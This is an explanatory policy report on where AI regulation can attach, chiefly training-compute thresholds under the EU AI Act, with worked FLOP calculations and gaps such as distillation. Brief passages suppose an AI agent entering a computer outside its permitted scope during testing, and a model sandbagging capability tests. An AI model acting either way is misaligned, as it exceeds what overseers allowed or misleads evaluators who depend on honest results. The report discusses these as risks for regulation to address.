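# Choosing what AI regulation should target: training data, model size, training techniques, behaviour or deployment

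## Where a rule on AI can attach and how to compare the options

AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules that govern how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Each rule acts on a regulatory target, such as a dataset, a training run, a finished model, a use or a company. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press called all of them "AI legislation", though they dealt with different problems, including deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue systems.

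Most of these rules concern a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone who has the parameters and suitable hardware can run the model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counts the weights and source code as the model, and everything around them, such as the customer interface, as the system. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and go into many products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though each law draws that line differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that could pose severe risks to public safety.

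### One model from data to use

Many parties are involved in building and using a general-purpose model before any harm occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein sort them into chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. One firm can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and runs its own chatbot.

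The company begins with data. It scrapes some from the web, buys some from brokers, and pays labelling firms or crowdworkers for the rest. Outsiders see little of this. *Governance Targets*, part of the French Center for AI Safety's (CeSIA) online textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, notes that the quantity of data can be measured, but its quality, its content and what a model will learn from it are much harder to judge. Data is also easy to copy, which makes it hard to track. Regulators could hold both the supplier and the developer responsible for the data. But the supplier may be in another country, and "supplier" is hard to define. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a narrow definition leaves out web scrapers, while a broad one includes Wikipedia and individual bloggers.

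The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data, and training adjusts its parameters in response to its errors. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, not the number per second. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. According to Heim and Koessler, one NVIDIA A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore keep about 53,000 of these chips busy for a week, and would need more chips in practice because they rarely sustain their rated speed.

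A company cannot easily hide a run of that size. According to CeSIA, signs of one include a power draw often in the hundreds of megawatts, characteristic network traffic, hardware shipping records, waste heat and the construction of substations. Cloud providers, who charge by usage, already measure what their customers consume. So a regulator can find at least two parties at this stage, the developer and whoever rents it the machines, with the chip makers further up the supply chain. These signs show that a large run is under way, but very little about what the model is learning.

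The developer then shapes the raw model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, something scores the results, and training adjusts the parameters towards higher scores. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning (further training of an already pre-trained model) usually used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The figure was 14% for the largest general case they knew of and about 200% for a small robotics model, which was an exception. Yet the improvements made after pre-training could match those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Those figures predate the large reinforcement-learning runs of the last two years, so the share of compute has probably grown. Outsiders can still learn less from physical traces than they could during pre-training, because a data centre running reinforcement learning may look much like one serving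 customers, and only the developer knows what it chose to reward.

A different company can also enter at this point through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains much of the larger model's ability. Anderljung and colleagues describe an early case from March 2023, when Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train a freely circulating model further on sample answers from an OpenAI model. The result was less capable than the OpenAI model, but the researchers didn't need that model's parameters or a large training run.

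Testing happens during or after training. In an automated evaluation, software runs the test and scores it. In a human evaluation, people probe the model, grade its work or take part in a trial with it. Outsiders learn the results if the developer publishes them or invites in an evaluator such as the non-profit METR or the British government's AI Security Institute. The developer is still the obvious party to hold responsible, but it has a motive to tune the model to the test.

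Many developers then use the model inside the company before releasing it to customers. This internal deployment may continue after release. It is probably the hardest stage for outsiders to observe, because they can't buy the product and there are no customers to complain. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example that it is hard to monitor whether a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments. Enforcement therefore relies on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and uncover less. Responsibility is easy to assign, however, because the same company makes and uses the model. Outsiders can also pose a danger at this stage, and Anderljung and colleagues note that a thief can take a model before its release.

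Outsiders can therefore see a model fairly well during pre-training, poorly during later training, testing and internal use, and well again from release onwards. A regulator who wants to know what happens in those middle stages has to require the developer to report it.

At release, the developer decides whether to publish the model's weights or keep them and sell access. If it sells access, outsiders can test the model themselves, and the developer can still alter it, restrict it or switch it off. Nobody has that control once the weights are public. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. According to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites within a week, in breach of the terms.

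The last stage is use. A bank, a hospital or a software firm builds the model into a product and becomes its deployer, and end users use the product as they like. If the model runs on hardware inside a machine such as a car, a drone or a robot, it is an embedded model, and the machine's manufacturer and operator might also be held responsible. Harm becomes visible at this stage, through complaints, lawsuits and incident reports. American regulators already collect reports of crashes from makers of autonomous vehicles and of adverse events from makers of medical devices. But blame is also hardest to assign at this stage. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine a chatbot that gives plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have filtered the text, and the user could have checked the advice.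 Each could have prevented the harm by taking on some burden, and reasonable people will disagree about whose burden would have been smallest.

### Trigger and duty

A rule has a trigger, which is the test for whether it applies, and a duty, which is what it requires. Debates about AI often confuse the two.

In the European Union's AI Act, the trigger for extra regulation is training compute, but a central duty is to test the model's behaviour. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, run model evaluations, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties don't require the provider to use less compute, so the objection that "the law limits the size of models" confuses the trigger with the duties.

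In other laws, the duty applies to the same activity that triggers it. Illinois, for example, requires companies to obtain consent before they collect biometric data, such as face scans. For AI licensing, *The AI Regulator's Toolbox*, a catalogue of proposals on the forum LessWrong, describes licences that could attach either to an organisation or to a specific training run.

Separating the trigger from the duty matters because a bad trigger catches the wrong models, while a bad duty makes developers do something useless even when the trigger catches the right ones. Whether a trigger is good enough also depends on the duty it imposes. Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (roughly, its error on the training task), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They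 still defend compute as a first filter, arguing that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties and that a more exact measure may justify heavier, final ones. Under their approach, developers would have to test models that use enough training compute, and add safeguards if the test results call for them. They would allow a few precautions from the start, provided the developer can drop them if the tests find no need.

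Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what needs a closer assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates. The number of users is a poor measure of a platform's effects on people, but it determines which platforms have to examine those effects. The US Environmental Protection Agency likewise screens sites by their concentration of contaminants, and only those above a threshold get a full risk assessment.

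The weakness in this defence is that a light duty makes it tolerable to catch too many models but doesn't help when the trigger misses one, because that model never reaches a later test. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could present significant risks, and they leave those to other laws. They think most requirements in a full framework should not depend on compute. They would have copyright and privacy rules cover every general-purpose model, and discrimination rules depend on the application. The safety of the filter therefore depends partly on whether those other laws exist.

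### Six questions for comparing targets

Some regulatory targets are plainly better than others for a given purpose, and six questions bring out most of the differences:

1. How early can a regulator see it?
2. How well can anyone measure it?
3. How closely does it track the harm?
4. How easily can a developer evade it?
5. Who bears the cost?
6. How fast does it go out of date?

None of the six criteria is new. Heim and Koessler discuss a counterpart of each, but they do so to argue for a single measure, training compute. Three more general sets of criteria overlap with the list and with one another. Anderljung and colleagues set out what a legal definition of a frontier model should achieve. CeSIA has a three-part test for any governance target: measurability, controllability and meaningfulness. Martinet, Grey and Cizem keep this test unchanged in *Governance*, a later version of the same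 textbook chapter. Curl and Rozenshtein offer seven factors for designing a rule.

The criterion of earliness comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who argue that if a rule governs how a company develops a model, the company must be able to tell before it begins whether the rule will apply. This favours targeting a model's data, algorithms and compute over anything learned from the finished model, such as the results of capability tests. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, and has good reason to because training runs are expensive.

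All of the published sets of criteria address measurement. CeSIA wants a target that regulators can track and verify. Anderljung and colleagues want a precise definition that a non-expert could in principle apply, and that takes little effort to apply to a given case. Curl and Rozenshtein emphasize whether anyone can observe compliance, and they draw on research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A rule that inspectors can check may therefore do more good with a modest fine than an uncheckable rule with a huge one.

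The sources differ slightly on how closely a rule's target should match the harm. Anderljung and colleagues borrow the legal standard that a definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. CeSIA's "meaningfulness" standard is easier to satisfy, because a target only has to shape what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. Compute easily qualifies, since training a frontier model requires a great deal of it. But a regulator may learn almost nothing about a particular harm from something that shapes capability in general. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules acting far upstream, on chips or computing power, are blunt because they fall on medical research as heavily as on weapons work. Downstream rules can pick out a single use, but they require monitoring a great many uses.

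Heim and Koessler discuss evasion most fully. They argue that a developer using the same algorithms cannot cut its compute without making the model less capable, whereas it could adjust its score on a known benchmark without losing capability. CeSIA's "controllability" is a related criterion, but it concerns whether the authorities have any way to influence the target. Both criteria are needed because, for example, even if a regulator restricts a dataset, a developer may obtain much the same information by distillation from a model that has already learned it. Developers can also get around compute thresholds, as Anderljung and colleagues themselves point out. One company can publish a model that falls below a threshold, and another can train it further until the total is well above.

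One reason Anderljung and colleagues give for targeting compute is that developers who can afford a very large training run can generally afford to comply with a rule about it. Curl and Rozenshtein consider who else pays. Developers bear the cost of prevention at first, but usually pass it on to their customers. If a rule acts only after the harm, the victims pay first and then have to seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive. Curl and Rozenshtein also recommend the old tort law principle of placing responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, though they admit that this person can be hard to identify, as the false medical advice shows.

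All the measures a rule might use become outdated, but at different speeds. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the threshold could fall according to a formula. Heim and Koessler consider compute more durable than capability benchmarks, which may become outdated quickly.

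The six questions leave out two of Curl and Rozenshtein's concerns that should be considered alongside them. One is whether a rule concentrates power in a few large firms, as licences and heavy testing duties may well do. The other is whether regulation is the right tool, since better cyber defences or a government's own purchasing standards might achieve more. The answers to the six questions will also conflict. Heim and Koessler expect a frequent trade-off between how easy something is to measure and how well it tracks risk. Timing adds to the difficulty, because an actual injury is a perfect indicator of harm but comes too late for a rule to prevent it.

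### Why the harm comes first

Policymakers have to decide which harm they want to prevent before they can judge how closely a target tracks it. In Heim and Koessler's sequence, policymakers first identify the risks, then work out which models could pose them, which metrics pick out those models, what threshold to set and what requirements to impose. Curl and Rozenshtein also begin their primer with the choice of risk, and illustrate it with Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53, which the press has covered as landmark AI laws. The Colorado law, enacted in 2024, addresses discrimination by automated systems that make important decisions about people, while SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models. A legislature that copied either one to "regulate AI" would leave the other problem almost untouched.

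Lawmakers may not always be able to name the harm. Anderljung and colleagues stress that abilities may appear in a general-purpose model unexpectedly, even after release, and in 2023 they knew of no rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would have dangerous ones. A list of specific harms would miss any that nobody foresaw. They propose defining harms by severity, as a severe risk to public safety, and letting an expert regulator keep and revise a list of dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that the regulator may keep stretching the list. This approach still states the harm first, though in broader terms, and it excludes some harms, such as a biased loan decision, which injures someone but does not threaten public safety in this sense.

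Four harms show how much the answers can differ. In the first, a model helps someone make a biological weapon. In the second, a lender's model rejects an applicant because of bias. In the third, an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions) goes outside its permitted scope during a test, for instance by entering a computer the testers did not mean it to access. In the fourth, a delivery robot injures a pedestrian. The table gives the earliest stage at which someone could foresee each harm and do something about it.

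| Harm | Earliest stage for prevention | Who could act | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Data collection | Data supplier, developer | The ability grows out of harmless-looking data |
| Biased loan decision | Data collection | Developer of the scoring model, lender | Bias enters through the objective or the use of the score |
| Agent outside its scope in testing | Reinforcement learning | Developer | Good conduct in training does not carry over to the test |
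| Delivery robot injures someone | Testing, with the model inside the robot | The robot's maker | The street presents a situation that the tests left out |

For the biological weapon, a developer can start by leaving technical material on such weapons out of the training data. CeSIA names this as a concern of data governance, but warns that worrying abilities may also emerge from innocuous data, so later checks are still necessary. Prevention matters more for this harm than for any other on the list, because no court can undo it. But prevention could also hinder useful work, since a model that can discuss virology in detail may help to make a vaccine. Narrow systems can be dangerous as well as large general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who set a drug-discovery system to find the most toxic molecules it could, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including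 some known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such systems to more targeted rules.

The loan case also begins with data but is otherwise different. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that bias can come from unrepresentative records, from past prejudice preserved in those records, or from the objective a developer sets. Inspecting the data might reveal the first two. But unfair treatment shows in the lender's decisions, and judging those decisions requires a definition of fairness. Researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which are incompatible with one another. Heim and Koessler therefore want rules against bias at the point of application as well as on the model. The amount of computation behind the model is almost no guide to the risk, since a small scoring model can discriminate just as a large one can. The harm is slow enough for remedies after the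 event, but rejected borrowers often can't hire a lawyer to pursue them.

For the agent and the robot, where to place the rule is a matter of argument. The agent does its damage before release, so a rule triggered by release, sale or the number of users applies too late, however strict it is. Reinforcement learning is the first stage at which the developer scores the model's actions and can penalise those outside the permitted scope. But models sometimes behave differently when circumstances change, so relying on this training alone would be unwise, and a properly sealed test environment is a more dependable barrier. Outsiders can't observe the training or the test environment without the developer's help.

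The robot is the opposite case in almost every respect. The developer of a general-purpose model may never learn that its model is running in a robot on a pavement. A manufacturer that trains its own model can start reducing the risk of injury earlier, when it chooses the training data. But that risk depends on the robot's weight, speed, brakes and sensors as much as on the model's decisions. Nobody can measure the robot's stopping distance until the model is installed, but an inspector can then test it directly.

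## Setting a threshold by model size or training compute

Outsiders can observe pre-training earlier and more clearly than most of what follows it, so lawmakers worried about frontier models have tended to base their thresholds on it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is still law. Both governments assumed that the amount of compute used to train a model is a fair guide to what it can do.

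### Scaling laws as evidence of danger

The assumption comes from scaling laws, which describe the observed relationship between a model's loss and the resources spent on training it. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, by roughly the same proportion for each tenfold increase, so a developer can forecast the result of a large training run before paying for it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that the laws give a best ratio of compute to data. A developer who increases only one of them soon gets diminishing returns.

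But loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, and it can improve steadily while one skill stays at zero and then appears. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions could hardly add, subtract or multiply. Performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and kept improving with scale. The jump would have been hard to predict from the smooth decline in loss.

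Some researchers doubt that such jumps are real. They argue that the tests give no credit for near misses, and that scores that gave partial credit would have risen gradually. The objection is fair, but for many dangers only success matters. An attempt to break into a computer does no damage if it narrowly fails, so a regulator wants to know in advance when attempts will start to succeed.

The link between a model's abilities and the harm it causes is weaker still. Heim and Koessler point out that how dangerous an ability is depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Training compute doesn't indicate any of these.

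The executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Specialised biological tools, such as those that predict protein structure, generally use about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. Researchers have done little work on whether scaling laws hold for them. So scale is good evidence that a general-purpose model will be more capable overall, weaker evidence that it will have any particular dangerous ability, and perhaps hardly any evidence of what a specialised biological tool can do.

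### Two ways of counting

A developer can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

The first method uses the number of parameters, *P*, and the number of training tokens, *D*. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

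C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula is an approximation for dense models, meaning those that use all their parameters on every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of these. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

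6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's line.

The second method needs no knowledge of the model. It multiplies the number of chips, *N*, by the peak speed of each chip, *H*, by the average share of that speed that the chips achieved, *U*, and by the running time in seconds, *L*:

C = N × H × U × L

Suppose a company runs 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 70 days. The Commission takes the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion operations per second. Suppose also that the chips average 40% of it. Seventy days is about 6.05 million seconds, so the total is

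16,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The cluster would therefore take ten weeks to do the computation that the first method gives for Llama 3.1 405B. It would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 18 days.

Utilisation is the least certain number in this calculation. If the chips had averaged 50% of their peak speed, the total would be a quarter higher. Peak speed also depends on precision, because many chips perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less exact numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer has to use the peak speed for the precision it trained with.

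The developer can use the first method because it knows *P* and *D*, though it may regard both as trade secrets. Its cloud provider can use the second method to check the total without seeing the model or the data.

### Why parameter count is the worse measure

Parameters are simpler to count than operations. The AI Act says in a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article, that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The European Commission turned this into a compute figure because compute combines the number of parameters with the amount of training data.

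Two of the Commission's worked examples show that parameter and compute thresholds can cover different models. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much computation. A threshold of one billion parameters would cover only the first model, while a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover only the second.

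Mixture-of-experts models widen the gap. In these, the developer divides much of the network into sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them work on any given token. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active at a time. Only the active ones belong in the formula. If Mistral had trained it on the same 15.6 trillion tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, which is an assumption made here for comparison, the total would be

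6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This model has about two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and would have needed about an eighth of the compute. On that assumption, it would fall below the EU's threshold, while Llama is well above it. Putting all trillion parameters into the formula would give 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times too high.

The Llama model isn't necessarily the more capable of the two. Mistral's is newer and may well be better, for reasons that also count against compute thresholds. The specific problem with parameter thresholds is that developers can easily change the parameter count. Heim and Koessler note that a mixture-of-experts design can alter it greatly without making the model more capable. Pruning, which removes parameters after training, can lower it without making the model less capable. A company just above a parameter threshold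 could prune its model to get below it and keep nearly everything the regulator was worried about. Pruning doesn't lower the training compute total, because the operations already performed still count.

### The European Union's two lines

The EU uses compute twice, first to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all and then to decide whether it poses systemic risk.

The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is set in the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more compute than this and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission first proposed about 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. It raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models on its list, which academic groups and non-profits had built for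 research, were not representative of the models the Act should cover.

This threshold is only indicative, and what a model can do may override it in either direction. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even though it generates text. The same is true of a chess program or a weather model trained with as much compute. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

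The upper threshold has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as amended to 27 July 2026, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The standard is therefore relative, and the Commission expects it to move as models improve, but the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission uses its power to revise it.

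A provider should estimate the model's total training compute before it starts the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep track of compute in case later training takes the total above the threshold. Everything the same company does to the model after that run starts counts as part of the same model, so the company can't reset the total by renaming a new version.

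What to include in the total is harder to settle than the arithmetic. For the upper line, the Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then deals with particular cases:

| Computation | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public can't access, including samples later discarded | Yes |
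| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No |
| Running tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |

Reinforcement learning falls under the general rule because it updates the parameters. Under the exclusion for auxiliary models, a developer does not have to count the compute used to train a separate model that scores the results.

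#### Models that another company has modified

Thousands of companies adapt models that someone else trained, and the European Commission did not want to treat each of them as a provider. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant compute threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

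The Commission chose a fraction because training a model on the same extra data takes more compute when the model has more parameters. A fixed figure would have covered ordinary changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones. Anyone whose changes to a systemic-risk model pass the one-third threshold takes on the full systemic-risk duties. For other models, passing it brings duties that cover only the modification.

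The one-third test gives some odd results for the largest models. A third of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could use more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to alter that model and still not become a provider under this test. The test also fails to prevent part of the evasion by two companies described in the previous section. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and an unconnected company trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither company has to notify anyone, because the first company's own total is below the threshold and the second has added only 22% of the original compute, too little to become a provider. The Commission could still designate the model if it found out about it.

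#### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it should be exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must do so when it notifies the Commission, and must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider would most naturally argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The guidelines call for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advise the provider to add details of the architecture, data and training techniques. Safeguards do not justify an exemption, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk.

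The provider's duties continue after it files the argument and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts. A substantial change in the facts reopens the question. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include the model's size, data, capabilities and number of users. A provider whose model is designated this way can request a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

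These rules are now enforceable, because the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments of July 2026 delayed many of the Act's other duties but left those for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

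### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a filter, outlined in the previous section, rests largely on a comparison with the alternatives, the most obvious of which is testing what a model can do. Forecasts of particular abilities before training are unreliable, and even with a finished model, small changes in the wording of a question can produce large changes in the answer. Testers can also miss an ability that a model has. Heim and Koessler add that a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A regulator who has to choose among many models at once needs a measure that is cheaper and harder to distort.

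Compute also separates rich developers from poor ones. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming what they called a rather optimistic price. Those figures exclude salaries and experiments. A test of revenue or spending would measure a developer's resources more directly.

How high to set the threshold depends on how cautious a regulator wants to be. Heim and Koessler describe three positions relative to the frontier, which in mid-2024 they placed between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A threshold above the frontier, like the American one, covers only models more powerful than any yet built, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A threshold at the frontier, like the European one, also covers the best current models, so the government can check what companies say about them.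 A threshold below the frontier adds a margin of safety but also covers many harmless models. They also suggest that a regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower than it otherwise would, to allow for improvements that developers will learn to make after pre-training.

### What a compute threshold misses

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who wrote an essay on their limits while leading the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the essay for policymakers. Cohere sells its own models, so it has an interest in where regulators set thresholds. The summary compares compute thresholds with those in other fields, such as low birth weight in medicine or the distance between aircraft and obstacles near an airport. Those thresholds work because what they measure is directly linked to the harm. According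 to the summary, compute has no such direct link to harm from AI.

The primer's main evidence is that small models often outperform large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama 3 with 8 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. The primer credits better data, fine-tuning and architectures. But these comparisons are of parameter counts, not training compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it is trained for long enough, as the Commission's 600-million-parameter example did. The evidence therefore weakens the case for a size threshold more than the case for a compute threshold. It still shows that models from different years, trained in different ways, can't be ranked by scale alone.

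The primer's statement that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds was already out of date for the EU. It was true of the US threshold, but by July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name one model, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported it to be above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it as well.

#### Reinforcement learning and inference

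Caputo, by contrast, accepts that scale used to predict capability but argues that this may be ending. In early 2025 he cited reports that several leading companies had been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs. He also cited researchers who blamed a shortage of good text, though he noted that others disagreed. Capabilities kept improving because developers had found other methods, mainly reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Caputo thought a cutoff based on training compute would miss gains from reasoning unless regulators stretched the words of Article 51 quite far.

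Some months later the Commission did stretch them, with a rule that counts all compute contributing to a model's capability. This includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason and the generation of private synthetic data for it. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning used too little compute to matter much, and partly because downstream developers fine-tune so often that measuring it each time would be a great burden. The first reason has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown. But they also argued that scaling laws describe what a model gains from pre-training compute and give no basis for adding other kinds to it. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one used for pre-training, or much less. The European total is therefore more complete than a count of pre-training alone, but harder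 to interpret.

The Act counts computation used before deployment, so it leaves out inference, the compute a model uses to answer questions. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then lets customers choose how long it works on each problem, or has it write a hundred solutions and select the best. The model may now solve problems it couldn't solve at release, though its training compute hasn't changed. A regulator could count inference instead, but a large total would mainly reflect a large number of customers, since a popular model may use more compute answering harmless questions in a year than its developer used to train it.

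#### Distillation

The exclusion for parent models creates a gap in the compute count. Suppose a company uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of worked answers, keeps them private, and trains a new 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹², or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The company must also count the compute used to generate the answers. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, which adds 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹², or 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. It excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model, on which the small model's abilities depend. If the answers were already public, the company would count only the 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the small model.

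The Commission had some reason for this. If a parent model's compute counted, almost any small model trained on a large one's output would exceed the threshold, and regulators would have to oversee many minor models with systemic-risk duties. A distilled model is usually weaker than its parent, which in most cases has already been subject to the rules. But the distilled model may acquire its parent's skills without its safeguards, and a different company may control it.

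All three gaps can apply to a single small reasoning model. Its developer distils it from a large model, adds a modest amount of reinforcement learning and runs it for a long time at inference. These are ordinary engineering steps, and because small models are cheap to run, a developer has commercial reasons to take them without intending to evade the law. Missing such models is the most serious weakness of using compute as a trigger. The EU's answer is to let the Commission designate them. Caputo's doubt about this seems right. Designation works while officials can watch the few well-known companies that lead the field, but it works less well as strong models come from many more places.

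Anyone could at least detect this failure by comparing the Commission's published list with public test results. If unlisted models regularly score as well as listed ones, either dangerous models are falling below the threshold or the weaker listed models no longer belong on the list.

### How a fixed line drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. The estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, which is about 2.5 times a year. Current estimates are nearer three times a year. At that rate, what took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start takes

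10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

after three years. An ability that first appeared in a model ten times over the EU's line is by then available to models at little more than a third of it. The crossing comes after about two years and one month, or two and a half years at the slower rate.

The cost falls even faster because chips also improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of the $70 million run of 2024 to about $1 million by 2027. These are averages over many tasks, and a particular dangerous ability might become cheaper sooner or later than that.

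One proposed remedy is to count effective compute, which is the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. The 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the calculation above would then count as 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now. The result depends heavily on which test is chosen to compare performance, and nobody can know it until the developer has finished the model. Effective compute therefore brings back most of the testing difficulties that ordinary compute avoids.

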